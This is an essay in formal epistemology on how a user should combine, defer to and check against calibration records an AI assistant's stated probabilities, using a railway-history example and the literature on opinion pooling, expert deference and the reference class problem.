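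This result depends on several conditions, which Pettigrew and Weisberg take from earlier work by Franz Dietrich and develop further. The hypotheses must be about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin, and your evidence must be independent of your friend's given any one of them. You must also agree about how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and your friend must have started with no preference among the hypotheses. If your friend did have a preference and you know what it was, you can divide it out, which is the same step as removing the base rate from the assistant's 80%. If you don't know what it was, multiplying the two opinions will mix your friend's starting opinion into yours. Whether you want that may depend on whether you respect your friend's judgement.

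Multiplying odds can give a badly wrong answer when the first of these conditions isn't met. Suppose you and your friend each get 15 heads in 20 tosses, and tell each other only how likely you think heads is on the *next* toss. With the same starting point as before, you would both say about 73%. Together you have seen 30 heads in 40 tosses, which supports about 74%, but multiplying your odds gives 88%. Although the rule works for the coin's bias, it fails for the next toss because the second batch of tosses tells you more about the coin without making it less random. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that a slightly adjusted form of averaging is correct for predictions like this.

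Enough good evidence would settle whether a railway ran in 1950, unlike the result of the next coin toss, so combined reports about the railway can approach certainty. But if a user asks whether it will rain next month, there may be a limit to how confident any evidence could make her.

One well-known fault of averaging is that the result can depend on the order in which the listener hears her sources. Easwaran and colleagues consider a listener with a credence of 0.3 who hears from one source at 0.5 and another at 0.8. If she averages her credence with each source's in turn, she ends at 0.6 when she hears the 0.8 last and at 0.525 when she hears it first. With upco, she ends at about 0.63 in either order.

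Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, turn this into a more general argument. When a listener changes her credence in one claim, she usually has to adjust her credences in related claims as well. The standard method, named after Richard Jeffrey, keeps her conditional credences fixed. If she thought a large hotel 75% likely given a railway, she still thinks so after becoming more confident of the railway. Pettigrew and Weisberg ask which rules for combining two probabilities, used together with Jeffrey's method, always give the same final opinions whichever source the listener hears first. They consider rules with four properties:

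- when the source says 50%, a listener who starts higher also ends higher;
- two people who are both at 50% stay there;
- the result doesn't jump suddenly as the listener's starting credence changes;
- swapping the listener's number with the source's makes no difference.

Averaging has all four. But among the rules that do, only upco always makes the order irrelevant.

Suppose, using their numbers, that the user has a credence of 0.4 that the town had a railway. She thinks a large hotel is 75% likely if it did and one-third likely if it didn't. One source says it is 80% confident of the railway, and another says it is 60% confident of the hotel. With upco, the user ends with a credence of about 0.76 in the railway in either order. With averaging, she ends at 0.603 if she hears about the railway first and at 0.610 if she hears about the hotel first. The order makes only a small difference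 here, much smaller than the difference between averaging and upco.

It seems to me fair to put the point more plainly than the theorem does.

A rule can give the same answer whichever source the user hears first and still be wrong. If both sources got their figures from the same old guidebook, upco counts the guidebook twice in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that exceptions to the fourth property are common, since one party is often better informed than the other.

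Averaging also makes credences about unrelated matters depend on each other. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people agree that two coin tosses are independent, but one thinks each coin has a one-third chance of landing heads and the other thinks two-thirds. If the first person averages their credences in the four possible outcomes and then learns that the first coin landed heads, her credence that the second will land heads rises from 1/2 to 5/9. If she uses Upco instead, it stays at 1/2.

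But 5/9 is the right answer for a listener who thinks that one of the two people is exactly right about both coins and has no idea which. A head on the first toss is then some evidence for the person who gave heads the higher probability. Averaging suits a listener who is choosing between two sources in this way, but not one who thinks each source has evidence the other lacks, because she doesn't have to choose between them.

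### Why agreement can raise confidence

If two sources with different evidence favor the same conclusion, a listener can reasonably be more confident in it than either source is. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy. Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 0.5 that the railway ran, half of such claims are true, and two calibrated sources with independent evidence each say they are 70% confident that it did. Each report multiplies her odds by 7/3, so her new odds are 49 to 9, or a credence of about 0.84.

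Averaging can never produce a credence outside the range of the two it combines. Easwaran and colleagues use an example from David Christensen to show that this is a serious fault. A doctor works out a dose and is 97% confident that it is right, after allowing for her own possible mistakes. An equally good colleague works it out independently and is 96% confident of the same dose. If the first doctor averages, her colleague's agreement makes her *less* confident. With upco, her confidence rises above 99.8%, because the dose is wrong only if both doctors made a mistake.

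Synergy can also lower a listener's confidence. Suppose that 90% of such towns had a railway, and that two calibrated sources who know this each report 70% confidence, on independent evidence, that a given town had one. Since 70% is below the base rate, each source must have found evidence against a railway in that town. Combining their evidence lowers the listener's confidence from 90% to about 38%, which is below both reports. Someone who saw only the two reports might think they confirmed each other.

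The effect grows quickly as sources are added. Easwaran and colleagues compare it to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each juror is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the number of votes on each side. Ten jurors who all agree therefore support a verdict exactly as strongly as 1,010 jurors who outvote 1,000. Easwaran and colleagues say that many people find this counterintuitive, but that it is correct if the jurors are independent. People have some reason to resist it, because a large group of independent jurors who were each right 80% of the time would almost never split so evenly. Anyone who saw such a split should doubt that the jurors were that reliable or that they were independent.

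Synergy is consistent with van Elswyk's rule that a speaker's word, taken alone, warrants no more confidence than she signalled. When two speakers each signal 70% and the listener moves to 84%, each report by itself still supports only 70%. The additional confidence comes from the fact that the speakers reached their figures independently, which neither of them vouched for. If a friend asks the listener why she is so confident, she can refer him to the two speakers for their figures, but she herself has to defend the claim that they are independent.

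The rule is harder to justify when a listener gives a source extra weight. Upco lets her do this by raising the source's odds to a power, so a weight of 2 treats one report as if two independent sources had made it. If she starts at 0.5 and a source with a weight of 2 says 80%, she ends at about 0.94. Easwaran and colleagues find this curious, since she respects the source highly but thinks he has underestimated his own evidence. She could have good reason to think so if his past reports of 80% had come true 94% of the time. Without evidence like that, she would be claiming more than he did based only on his report.

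How far synergy should go also depends on what the sources have evidence about. Easwaran and colleagues describe an urn of coins, some fair and some that land heads two-thirds of the time. Two people draw a coin together, and on independent evidence about the urn's contents they each have a credence of 0.6 that it will land heads. Upco gives 0.69. That can't be right, because no coin in the urn has a chance of heads above 0.67. Their evidence concerns which kind of coin they drew, so they should apply the rule to that question. Each is 60% confident that the coin is biased, their combined confidence is 69%, and their credence in heads rises only to about 0.62. (The paper gives 0.63, which is slightly too high.)

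### Reports with a common origin

All of these gains depend on the sources being independent. Suppose the user finds two articles online, each giving a 70% probability that the town had a railway. She starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 after reading the first. Then she learns that the second article's writer copied the figure from the first. The second article would have given the same figure whether or not the town had a railway, so its likelihood ratio, given the first, is 1, and she should stay at 0.7.

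She often won't know whether one writer copied the other. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of it, and that a writer working independently would give a figure of 70% in 35% of cases if the railway ran and in 15% if it didn't. After the first article, the chance of seeing "70%" in the second is 0.675 if the railway ran (half of 1 plus half of 0.35) and 0.575 if it didn't. The ratio is only about 1.17, which raises her credence from 0.7 to about 0.73. Although she gave copying an even chance, the result is much closer to 0.70 than to 0.84 because the agreement itself makes copying more likely.

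Sources can lose their independence by talking to each other. Easwaran and colleagues consider a listener with a credence of 0.8 and two sources with credences of 0.6. If she consults the sources separately, upco raises her credence to 0.9. If the sources first update on each other's credences, each will report 0.69. Applying upco to both new reports would then raise her credence to 0.95, as though she had heard from four people, because each source's original opinion is now part of both reports. She can correct for this by giving each report a weight of one half, which brings her back to 0.9.

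Weights can also account for partial dependence. If a listener thinks five sources are worth only three independent ones, she can give each a weight of 3/5. Easwaran and colleagues suggest this but leave open whether there is any simple formula for correlated sources in general. The listener also can't determine the weights from the reports alone, because two figures of 70% look the same whether or not one writer copied the other.

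This is one reason to doubt that any rule for combining credences can work on the numbers alone. Eder, in *Disagreement in a Group*, makes a related objection that groups who compromise by averaging their credences neglect the evidence behind them. Eder contrasts two earlier examples. In Richard Feldman's, one detective has evidence against a suspect called Lefty and another has evidence against Righty. In Adam Elga's, two friends study the same statistics on whether the death penalty deterred crime and reach opposite conclusions. The detectives can give each other new facts, while the friends can offer only a second judgement of the same facts. Eder proposes that group members combine their evidence and their ways of reasoning from it, rather than only the resulting credences.

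A second judgement of the same facts can still be strong evidence. Easwaran and colleagues discuss another of Christensen's examples, in which friends at a restaurant each work out their share of the bill in their heads. They all see the same total, so they share all their evidence. But if two of them get the same answer, each should become much more confident of it, because people tend to make different slips in arithmetic. Upco still applies in full, because the friends' mistakes are independent.

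In other cases a second judgement helps only a little. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists with the same data, both certain that the data support rain to a degree of either 0.6 or 0.4. Each is 75% confident that the figure is 0.6, so each has a credence of 0.55 in rain. When they learn that they agree, they should become 90% confident that 0.6 is correct, which raises their credence in rain to 0.58. Further agreement could take it close to 0.6 but no higher, because the data they share support rain to a degree of 0.6 at most.

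Suppose a user asks the same AI model in three separate conversations whether the railway ran, and each time it says "Yes, I'm 80% confident." If she starts at even odds and treats the three answers as independent, her odds become 64 to 1, or a credence of more than 0.98. But the answers all come from the same model. If it learned from a website with a mistake about the town's history, it will probably repeat that mistake each time.

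Repetition can still expose some errors. Models usually generate their answers with an element of chance, so a slip in one answer may not recur in the next. Imagine 100 questions on which the assistant says "80%" and is right about 80. Of the 20 errors, 16 come from something false in its training and would recur every time, while 4 are chance slips. If the user keeps asking, the 4 slips will eventually show up as inconsistent answers. Even if the assistant never wavers on the questions it gets right, the ones that survive will be 80 correct answers and 16 errors. No amount of repetition takes her above about 0.83. (How often real models repeat their errors across samples is an empirical question.)

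Asking a different company's model may help more, but two models can have learned from the same web pages. If two calibrated models both say 80% on an evenly split question and their errors are independent, the user should end at about 0.94. If they always make the same errors, she should stay at 0.8. Giving each report a weight of three-quarters would put her at about 0.89, but that weight is only a guess about how much the models have in common. To check it, she would need to look at questions where *both* models said 80% and count how often the answer was yes. Each model's separate record of how often it is right when it says 80% would look the same in all three cases.

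## When to adopt the stated probability outright

The user who doubted the railway only because the town was tiny ended at exactly 0.8, the assistant's own figure. She multiplied odds to get there, but she could have copied the number. Philosophers call a source whose numbers a listener should copy an expert, and Haim Gaifman gave the standard definition in 1988. As Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, reports it, an expert is someone whose probability the listener would adopt merely on learning what it is. If *P* stands for the listener's credences before she hears the report, then for every number *x*

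$$P(H \mid \text{the expert's credence in } H \text{ is } x) = x$$

The expert need not be a person. *Deference Done Right* includes objective chances and one's own future credences among the things someone might defer to. We can use an assistant's stated confidence in place of a credence, since the equation works the same way whatever produced the number.

### What a deferring listener takes for granted

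Deference in this sense is a special case of conditioning. A listener who conditions on a report moves to the credence she already had in the claim given that report, and under Gaifman's equation this credence equals the number reported. The equation therefore restricts what she can think about the source beforehand. Her likelihood ratio for a report must fit the earlier formula for a calibrated source, with her own prior credence in place of the base rate. If she starts at 0.2, her ratio for "80%" must be 16, as it was for the tiny town. If she starts at 0.9, it must be 4/9, so she has to treat "80%" as evidence against the railway.

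To defer to an assistant, a listener must also have a present credence equal to the average of the probabilities it might state, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her credence in a claim about a tiny town is 0.2, and she thinks the assistant will say either "80%" or "10%". She can defer to it only if she thinks the chance of "80%" is one in seven. If she knows that it says "80%" about half of all tiny towns and "10%" about the rest, the average is 0.45. Either her 0.2 is too low or the assistant's figures are too high, so she can't keep both her credence and her deference.

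The equation also requires that, once she has the expert's number, nothing else she knows should make a difference to her credence in the claim. The same issue comes up with chances. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* discusses David Lewis's Principal Principle, which tells people to match their credences to the objective chances unless they have evidence of an extraordinary kind. Someone who has seen how a fair coin landed has such evidence and should ignore the chance of 0.5. Evidence is "admissible" if a person should keep deferring after getting it. A grandmother's memory of everyone travelling by bus is inadmissible if the assistant has no access to it.

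### Knowing more and judging better

How a listener should treat private evidence depends on why the source is an expert. Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* distinguishes database experts, who have more information than the listener, from analyst experts, who are better at assessing what a body of information supports.

Suppose the assistant is a database expert, in that it has read more timetables than the user, but she can judge her grandmother's memory as well as anyone. She should start from the assistant's 80% and adjust for her grandmother's memory herself, which again brings her to 50%.

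Now suppose she finds a letter from 1949 that mentions a suspension of passenger trains "for repairs". She guesses that this halves the odds, which would take her from 0.8 to about 0.67. But an analyst expert on railways might know that few lines suspended in this way ever reopened. Her guess about the letter is exactly the kind of judgement at which the analyst is better, so she shouldn't use it to correct the analyst's figure. She should ask how likely it is that trains ran in 1950 *given the letter*, and adopt the answer, which might be 0.3. Writing *E* for her evidence, the rule for an analyst is

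$$P(H \mid E \text{ and the expert's credence in } H \text{ given } E \text{ is } x) = x$$

An analyst can be worth consulting even if it knows nothing about the town. But she can't learn what she needs to know from the 80% it gave before it heard about the letter.

Most sources offer some information and some judgement, so a user who tells the assistant everything she knows and asks again can benefit from both. But weighing what a user says is a separate skill, and an assistant could be well calibrated on ordinary questions about railways and still give far too much weight to anything a user mentions. Some evidence is also hard to share. A user may know from long experience which of her grandmother's stories to trust without being able to say how she knows. She then has to judge the likelihood ratio herself, even if she isn't very good at it.

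### Why not always condition in full?

Roussos argues that conditioning every time is bad advice for real people, even if deference is a special case of conditioning. He has in mind policymakers who take advice from scientists. In his main example, you open a weather app and are completely surprised to see a 30% chance of a hurricane striking London on Thursday. According to supra-Bayesianism, you should condition on the app's report of 30%. Roussos raises four objections to this view.

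Roussos first argues that nobody can form a credence about every possible combination of expert reports. There are many experts, each could report any number about any of a vast range of claims, and their reports may depend on one another in complicated ways. A Bayesian can reply that someone's credences might change as the theory requires without any calculation, just as people catch balls without doing trigonometry. Roussos accepts this as a defence of a theory that interprets rational behaviour, but it doesn't help a policymaker who wants to know what to do, because she needs a procedure she can follow.

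Experts also talk about things that listeners have never considered. London doesn't get hurricanes, so you may have had no credence that one would strike on Thursday, let alone a credence that an app would give it a 30% chance. A Bayesian might say that conditional credences are only standards for responding to evidence, so a person can have the standard "defer to the forecast" without having thought about hurricanes. Roussos finds this partly convincing, but it covers only the claim in the report. To work out whether your parked car is at risk, you also need a credence that it will be damaged if there is a hurricane, and the standard doesn't supply one.

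His third objection is that conditioning lets credences based on ignorance affect the result. If you know nothing about hurricanes, it seems odd that your new credence should depend on your old one, or on how likely you thought this forecaster was to say exactly 30%.

The fourth objection to conditioning is that the reported number doesn't directly affect the result. Bayes' rule allows you to have a credence of 0.9 in a hurricane after hearing a report of 30%. Bayesians reply that this flexibility is a strength because it lets you consider who made the report and in what circumstances. Roussos agrees that this matters when you are judging the expert and the claim at the same time. But when an expert speaks within her field and gives no cause for suspicion, he thinks your credence should end up close to her number, and conditioning by itself doesn't guarantee that.

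The last two objections count more against particular starting credences than against conditioning. A listener who satisfies Gaifman's equation and conditions on the report will end up at the reported number, however ignorant she was before. Roussos recognises this and treats the equation as an improvement on unrestricted conditioning, but he thinks it leaves in place the problem of unfamiliar claims and part of the burden. The equation also singles out one kind of report, although experts also state conditional probabilities, comparisons and averages.

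### Letting the report set the credence

Roussos's alternative is to leave the report out of the listener's list of claims. He takes the idea from Richard Jeffrey's example of a person who looks at a cloth by candlelight. She thinks it is probably green but might be blue or, very improbably, violet. No sentence captures exactly what she saw, so she has nothing to condition on. Jeffrey instead describes the experience by its effect on her credences, which become, say, 0.7 for green, 0.25 for blue and 0.05 for violet. She then adjusts her other credences to fit.

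Roussos treats an expert's report in the same way. The report directly fixes the listener's new credence in the claim, and Jeffrey's method takes care of the rest. Take the user who thinks a large hotel is 75% likely with a railway and one-third likely without one. When the assistant says "80%", she sets her credence in the railway to 0.8, and her credence in the hotel becomes

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67$$

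She never needs a credence about what the assistant would say. The method suits this case as long as the assistant told her nothing about hotels.

The method extends to other kinds of report, such as the conditional probabilities that analyst experts often give. In another of Roussos's examples, a woman called Eva has a 4% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer because of her family history. She learns that one person in 1,000 has a certain mutation, and her doctor tells her that the risk for people who have it is about 23%. The doctor has not said whether Eva has the mutation, so her credence that she has it should stay at 0.001. Her overall risk becomes 0.23 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.999, which is still about 4%.

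Roussos's method also handles some unfamiliar claims. Suppose you had considered only rain and sunshine for Thursday, at 0.5 each, and then hear of a 30% chance of a hurricane. Under his method, you would give the hurricane 0.3 and divide the other 0.7 in the old proportions, so rain and sunshine get 0.35 each. But if you instead hear of a 60% chance of warm weather, the forecast doesn't determine your credence in warm rain, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

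The model makes deference easier to carry out, but a listener who uses it can't change her mind about the source based on its report. Roussos intends it for listeners who have already decided to trust the expert. His hurricane example fits this poorly, because many Londoners who saw such a forecast would first wonder whether the app had broken. To weigh that possibility, they would have to treat the report as evidence.

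Deference has a more serious limitation when experts disagree. If one expert gives the railway 80% and another gives it 60%, a listener who defers to each in turn will end with whichever figure she heard last. That is right when one expert has revised her opinion, but not when two experts hold different opinions. Roussos's approach can handle compatible reports, such as "above 50%" and "below 60%", by keeping the listener's credence between the two figures. He accepts that deference alone can't resolve contradictory reports, and suggests first combining the opinions or asking the experts to agree on a figure.

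Agreement is also a problem, because in this model ten experts who all say "70%" have the same effect as one. Yet two independent reports of "70%" can justify a credence of about 0.84, as in the earlier case of synergy. Gaifman's equation allows this. A listener can be disposed to adopt 0.7 after hearing from either source alone. The equation doesn't determine what she should adopt after hearing both, but her other credences can. Even listeners who usually defer therefore have a reason to retain conditioning as an option.

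### Experts who doubt themselves

Gaifman's equation has a different problem when an expert isn't sure that she deserves deference. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest and illustrate the problem with examples that contain only two possibilities.

Suppose a listener wants to defer to "the expert" on railway history, meaning whichever of two historians, Ada and Ben, is the better judge of it. The listener thinks each is equally likely to be the expert, and knows that Ada is 90% confident of being the expert and that Ben is 80% confident that he is.

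The usual principle, Reflection, extends Gaifman's equation to the expert's opinions as a whole. On the supposition that the expert has a certain set of opinions, the listener should share them. Suppose that the expert's opinions are Ada's. Reflection then requires a credence of 0.9 that Ada is the better judge. But on that supposition Ada *is* the better judge, so the listener's credence has to be 1. The same conflict arises with any modest expert, so nobody can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert is modest.

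That makes Reflection too strong, because the listener has good reason to want the expert's opinion here. The expert assigns the truth a probability of 0.9 if Ada is the better judge and 0.8 if Ben is, while the listener assigns it only 0.5 in either case.

Several philosophers have repaired the principle by having the listener adopt the opinions the expert would have *after learning that she is the expert*. Dorst and colleagues call this New Reflection. If Ada learned that she was the better judge, she would become certain of it, so the conflict disappears.

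The repair also gives a sensible result in the railway case. Suppose Ada has credence 0.9 that she is a better judge than Ben. Her credence that the line was open in 1950 is 0.85 if she is the better judge and 0.35 if Ben is, because she knows that he thinks it had closed. Her overall credence is therefore 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8. A listener who knows that Ada is the better judge should adopt 0.85, because Ada's 0.8 includes a doubt that the listener can rule out. Similarly, if an assistant lowered its figure because it might be weak on railway history, that figure would be too low for a user who knew it was strong on the subject.

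But New Reflection is too weak on its own. Suppose the expert is whichever historian is the better judge, Ada or Ben, and is only 20% confident of being the better judge. The listener, who still thinks the two equally likely to be the expert, satisfies New Reflection, because either historian would become certain on learning who the expert is. Yet she knows that the expert favours the wrong historian. If she lets the expert choose an even-money £1 bet on who is the better judge, she will certainly lose £1, whereas she expects to break even if she chooses for herself.

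Dorst and colleagues build their own account on this difference. On their view, you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let the expert's opinions settle it than your own. The decision combines the expert's probabilities with your preferences, so you don't have to share the expert's tastes. In the first example, the listener gains £1 for certain by letting the expert choose the bet. The expert is also closer to the truth than she is, whoever turns out to be the better judge, so she would let the expert's opinions settle every other decision about the matter too.

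With two candidates and two possibilities, as here, the general result reduces to two conditions. Ada must be at least as confident in herself as Ben is in her, and the listener's credence in Ada must lie between theirs. The first example meets both, because 0.5 lies between Ben's 0.2 and Ada's 0.9. It would fail if the listener were 95% confident in Ada, because the listener would then be more confident in her than either candidate is and would sometimes prefer to bet on their own opinion. The second example fails because Ada's confidence in herself is 0.2, below Ben's 0.8.

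Dorst and colleagues prove that preferring the expert's decisions is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. Under this principle, if the listener learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least a certain amount, her own estimate should be at least that amount too. For example, if she learns that the expert is at least 80% confident in a claim, she should be at least 80% confident in it herself. Because the principle only requires "at least", it can hold for a modest expert. When the listener learns that the expert is at least 90% confident in Ada, she becomes certain of Ada, which satisfies the principle because 1 is at least 0.9.

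A listener who defers in this way also expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The converse holds only if we count a wide range of measures as reasonable. It isn't enough for her to expect the expert to do better on one popular measure, the squared distance between a probability and the truth.

### Deferring on one question

So far the listener has deferred to the source on everything, but most deference covers only some questions. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. On a single question, preferring a source's decisions is different from adopting its probabilities, even if the source has no doubts about itself.

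We can adapt one of their examples to the railway. Suppose the user thinks that four cases are equally likely:

| The assistant's stated confidence | Did the railway run? |
|---|---|
| 100% | Yes |
| 60% | Yes |
| 60% | No |
| 0% | No |

With no report, her credence is 0.5, so she would decline a 55p ticket that pays £1 if the railway ran. If she uses the assistant's probability instead, she will buy the ticket in the first three cases and win in two of them, for an average gain of about 9p across the four. The assistant's figures also do better than her 0.5 at any other price. She should therefore defer to the assistant about the railway, in the sense used by Dorst and colleagues.

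But when the assistant says "60%", she should keep her credence at 0.5 rather than adopt its number, because the railway ran in only one of the two cases where it says that. If she hears the figure before deciding, she can buy the ticket only when the assistant says "100%", which raises her average gain to about 11p. Preferring the assistant's opinion to her own therefore gives her a reason to let it decide for her if those are the only two options, but not sufficient reason to believe its exact figure once she has heard it.

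Gallow uses similar names for a different distinction. For him, a listener defers *locally* if she satisfies Gaifman's equation for each claim separately, and *globally* if she adopts the expert's probabilities when she learns them all at once. Anyone who defers globally also defers locally, but Gaifman found a case where a listener defers locally without deferring globally.

Suppose a line closed in 1948, 1949 or 1950, and the user thinks each year is equally likely. The assistant always divides its confidence equally between the correct year and the next one on the list, going back to 1948 after 1950:

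| Year the line closed | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1949 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1950 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

If the user learns only that the assistant gives 1948 a probability of 50%, the line must have closed in 1948 or 1950. She has no reason to favor either, so her credence in 1948 should be 0.5, the same as the assistant's. The same reasoning applies to every claim about the year. For instance, the assistant gives "1948 or 1949" a probability of 50% if the true year is 1949 or 1950, and the claim is true in one of those two cases.

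She can defer to any one of the assistant's three probabilities, but not to all of them together, because learning all three lets her work out the year. The assistant would divide its confidence between 1948 and 1949 only if the closure was in 1948, so she should be certain of 1948 even though the assistant gives it only 50%.

Gallow proves that local and global deference differ only when an expert's opinions contain a ring like this one, with three or more possibilities and exactly half of the expert's probability on the true one. Even here, local deference fails once we include a fair coin toss unrelated to the railway. One claim we can then form is that the line closed in 1948, or else closed in 1949 and the coin landed heads. The assistant gives this claim a probability of 25% only if the line closed in 1949. A user who hears "25%" can therefore work out the year, and her credence in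 the claim should be 0.5, the chance of heads, rather than the 0.25 that local deference requires.

Gallow concludes that philosophers can ignore the difference between the two norms. That seems right for someone who defers on every claim, but his theorem doesn't cover a user who defers only about the railway. In the four-case example, she should want the assistant to decide for her, but she shouldn't adopt its 60% as her own probability.

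### When the user should move to 0.8

A user who follows Bayes' rule should adopt the assistant's stated 80% exactly when her credence in the claim about the railway, given that answer and everything else she knows, is 0.8. Gaifman's equation has to hold only for the number she has heard, so she could trust the assistant's "80%" while thinking that its "99%" was far too high.

A user should adopt an assistant's "80%" outright if that figure is accurate for questions like hers and nothing else she knows would change her credence once she has it. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.25 that a town had a station, because few towns of that size did. She should move to 0.8 if the assistant is right 80% of the time when it says "80%" about towns of that size. If she also remembers what her grandmother said about the buses, or has heard from a second source, she should move to 0.8 only if the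 assistant's figure already takes that evidence into account or the evidence makes no further difference.

A user can also arrive at 0.8 without deferring to the assistant. Suppose she knows that only 65% of the assistant's "80%" answers are true, so its answer alone would put her at 0.65. She also has a photograph that appears to show a passenger train in the town in 1950. Suppose the photograph is independent of the assistant's answer and about 2.15 times as probable if the railway ran as if it didn't. She then ends at 0.8, which matches the assistant's figure only by coincidence.

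In practice she may not know how accurate the assistant's figures are. Roussos defends deferring even to experts whose figures are imperfect, arguing that listeners don't know in which direction the experts err and should still expect to do better than they would with their own prior opinions. This supports moving to exactly 0.8 only if the possible errors balance. If she thinks the true rate for "80%" answers is equally likely to be 75% or 85%, her credence should be 0.8. But an 80% figure can be too low by at most 20 points and too high by up to 80. If she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 50% or 100%, her credence should be 0.75.

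## What a calibration record licenses

A user who doesn't know how accurate an assistant's figures are can check how its past answers turned out. Suppose she finds that 80% of the claims it marked "80%" were true. That looks like a good reason to take its 80% about the railway at face value. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Of the claims to which the assistant gave 80%, 80% have been true.
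2. The claim about the railway is like those claims.
3. The user knows nothing further that bears on whether the railway ran.

So her credence that the railway ran should be 0.8.

Roussos uses chance to explain why a listener should defer to a calibrated predictor. A listener who knows that a predictor is calibrated can project the past frequency onto new cases and treat each prediction as a signal of the chance. If known chances should guide her credences, she should then adopt the predicted probability as her own.

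In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) notes that part of the statistical literature calls an expert "well calibrated" if you will adopt the expert's prediction as your own, which is how Gaifman defined an expert. Counting a source's successes is not enough on its own to show that it is calibrated in this sense. Calibration in the sense of matching frequencies is easier to check but guarantees less, so the case for adopting a source's confidence also needs the other two premises.

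### How long a record she needs

Suppose the user has found only 20 answers marked "80%", and 13 of them were true. That is 65%, but a perfectly calibrated source would do that badly or worse about 9% of the time by chance. So the record is evidence of overconfidence, though not strong evidence.

How far it should move her depends on what she expected beforehand. If she began by treating every possible rate of truth from 0 to 100% as equally likely, her credence in the next claim marked "80%" should be

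$$\frac{13 + 1}{20 + 2} \approx 0.64$$

This starting point, a uniform prior, has the same effect as adding one imaginary true claim and one imaginary false claim to the record. Alternatively, she may have expected the assistant to be about right, as firmly as if she had already seen ten "80%" claims and eight had been true. Then her credence should be

$$\frac{13 + 8}{20 + 10} = 0.70$$

Both calculations follow Bayes' rule. With no record, her credence would be 0.5 from the first starting point and 0.8 from the second. The second therefore resembles the anti-reductionist's default trust, while the first gives the assistant's stated confidence no weight until a record supports it. The choice matters less as the record grows. After 1,000 answers with 650 true, both starting points lead to about 0.65.

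Few users will have 1,000 answers. If a user has 100 answers marked "80%" and 80 are true, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the underlying rate could be as low as 72% or as high as 88%. To reduce the margin to two points, she would need about 1,500 answers marked "80%". She would need many more to check the assistant's "70%" and "90%", unless she assumes that it errs similarly at neighbouring levels and pools the answers.

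A credence of 0.70 can be right even when its margin of error is wide. A user who reached 0.70 from the equivalent of 30 answers should pay the same for a bet on the next claim as one who reached it from 3,000, but should change their mind more readily. If the next ten "80%" claims all turn out true, the first user moves to about 0.78 and the second barely moves from 0.70.

### Which past claims are like this one

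Suppose the assistant has a long record of 1,000 answers marked "80%", half on history and half on chemistry, and 800 were right. The user finds that it was right on 475 of the 500 history questions (95%) and 325 of the 500 chemistry questions (65%). The assistant is perfectly calibrated overall at this level, but 80% is too low for history and too high for chemistry. Her question about the railway is a history question, so her credence in the answer should be 0.95.

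The overall 80% also depended on the mix of questions. If another user asks mostly about chemistry, the same assistant will look overconfident to him.

The railway question also belongs to many other groups, such as questions about transport, small towns or the year 1950. Suppose six of the 500 history questions concerned railways in small towns, and the assistant was right on three. The user now has rates of 80%, 95% and 50% to choose from, all correctly counted. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it isn't clear which frequency should set its probability.

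The narrowest class fits the question best, but six answers are very few. The user can compromise by starting from the wider class. If she gives the 95% for history the weight of ten answers and then adds the six, three of which were correct, she gets 12.5 out of 16, or about 0.78. If she gives it the weight of 40, she gets about 0.89. The right weight depends on how different she expects railways in tiny towns to be from the rest of history. She would need records for many other narrow topics to estimate that, and would have to decide which topics were comparable.

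Luck can also make a past class misleading. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn imagines a professor who lies to the first, third and fifth students who ask him a question on a given day, and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything he has told her is true. Asking him is still not a reliable way to form beliefs, and a longer run of the same luck wouldn't make it one. Dunn therefore measures reliability over nearby possible cases as well as actual ones. Users face a similar problem when a company replaces the model behind an assistant and keeps the name, because the old record, even if it is long and accurate, is of a different system.

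Computer scientists have tried to make the choice of class matter less. *Multicalibration* requires a source to be calibrated within many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. The source's history answers marked "80%" must be right about 80% of the time, and the same must hold for chemistry, small towns, and every other group on a list. To pass this test, the assistant above would have to stop giving history and chemistry the same figure. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) presents the requirement as a protection against discrimination in predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. It proves that for any collection of large groups, some predictor nearly meets the requirement and is only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

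The restriction to large groups matters because even 20 yes-or-no features of a question give more than a million combinations, and most of them will contain no past answers. Somebody also has to list the groups, and if nobody thought to include railways in tiny towns, a multicalibrated assistant can still be wrong about them half the time.

Two sources can even meet the same requirement and disagree about the same town. Suppose there are 200 tiny towns, 50 of each kind in this table:

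| | Had a mine | Had no mine |
|---|---|---|
| **On the coast** | 100% had a railway | 80% had a railway |
| **Inland** | 80% had a railway | 60% had a railway |

One assistant considers only whether a town is on the coast, and says "90%" for coastal towns and "70%" for inland ones. Another considers only whether a town has a mine, and says "90%" for towns with a mine and "70%" for the others. Both are calibrated for tiny towns. But for a coastal town with no mine, the first says 90% and the second says 70%, while the correct frequency is 80%.

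Someone with the outcomes for all 200 towns could discover this by looking at the towns where the assistants disagree. At most one assistant can be right about the frequency in those towns, and here neither is. This helps to explain why Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish between finding the probability of one individual event and making many predictions at once in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. They argue that the reference class problem is easier at scale, where purely statistical methods can efficiently reduce it, though these methods can't solve it for an individual case. The company that builds an assistant faces the problem in bulk, while a user with one question about one town faces the individual case.

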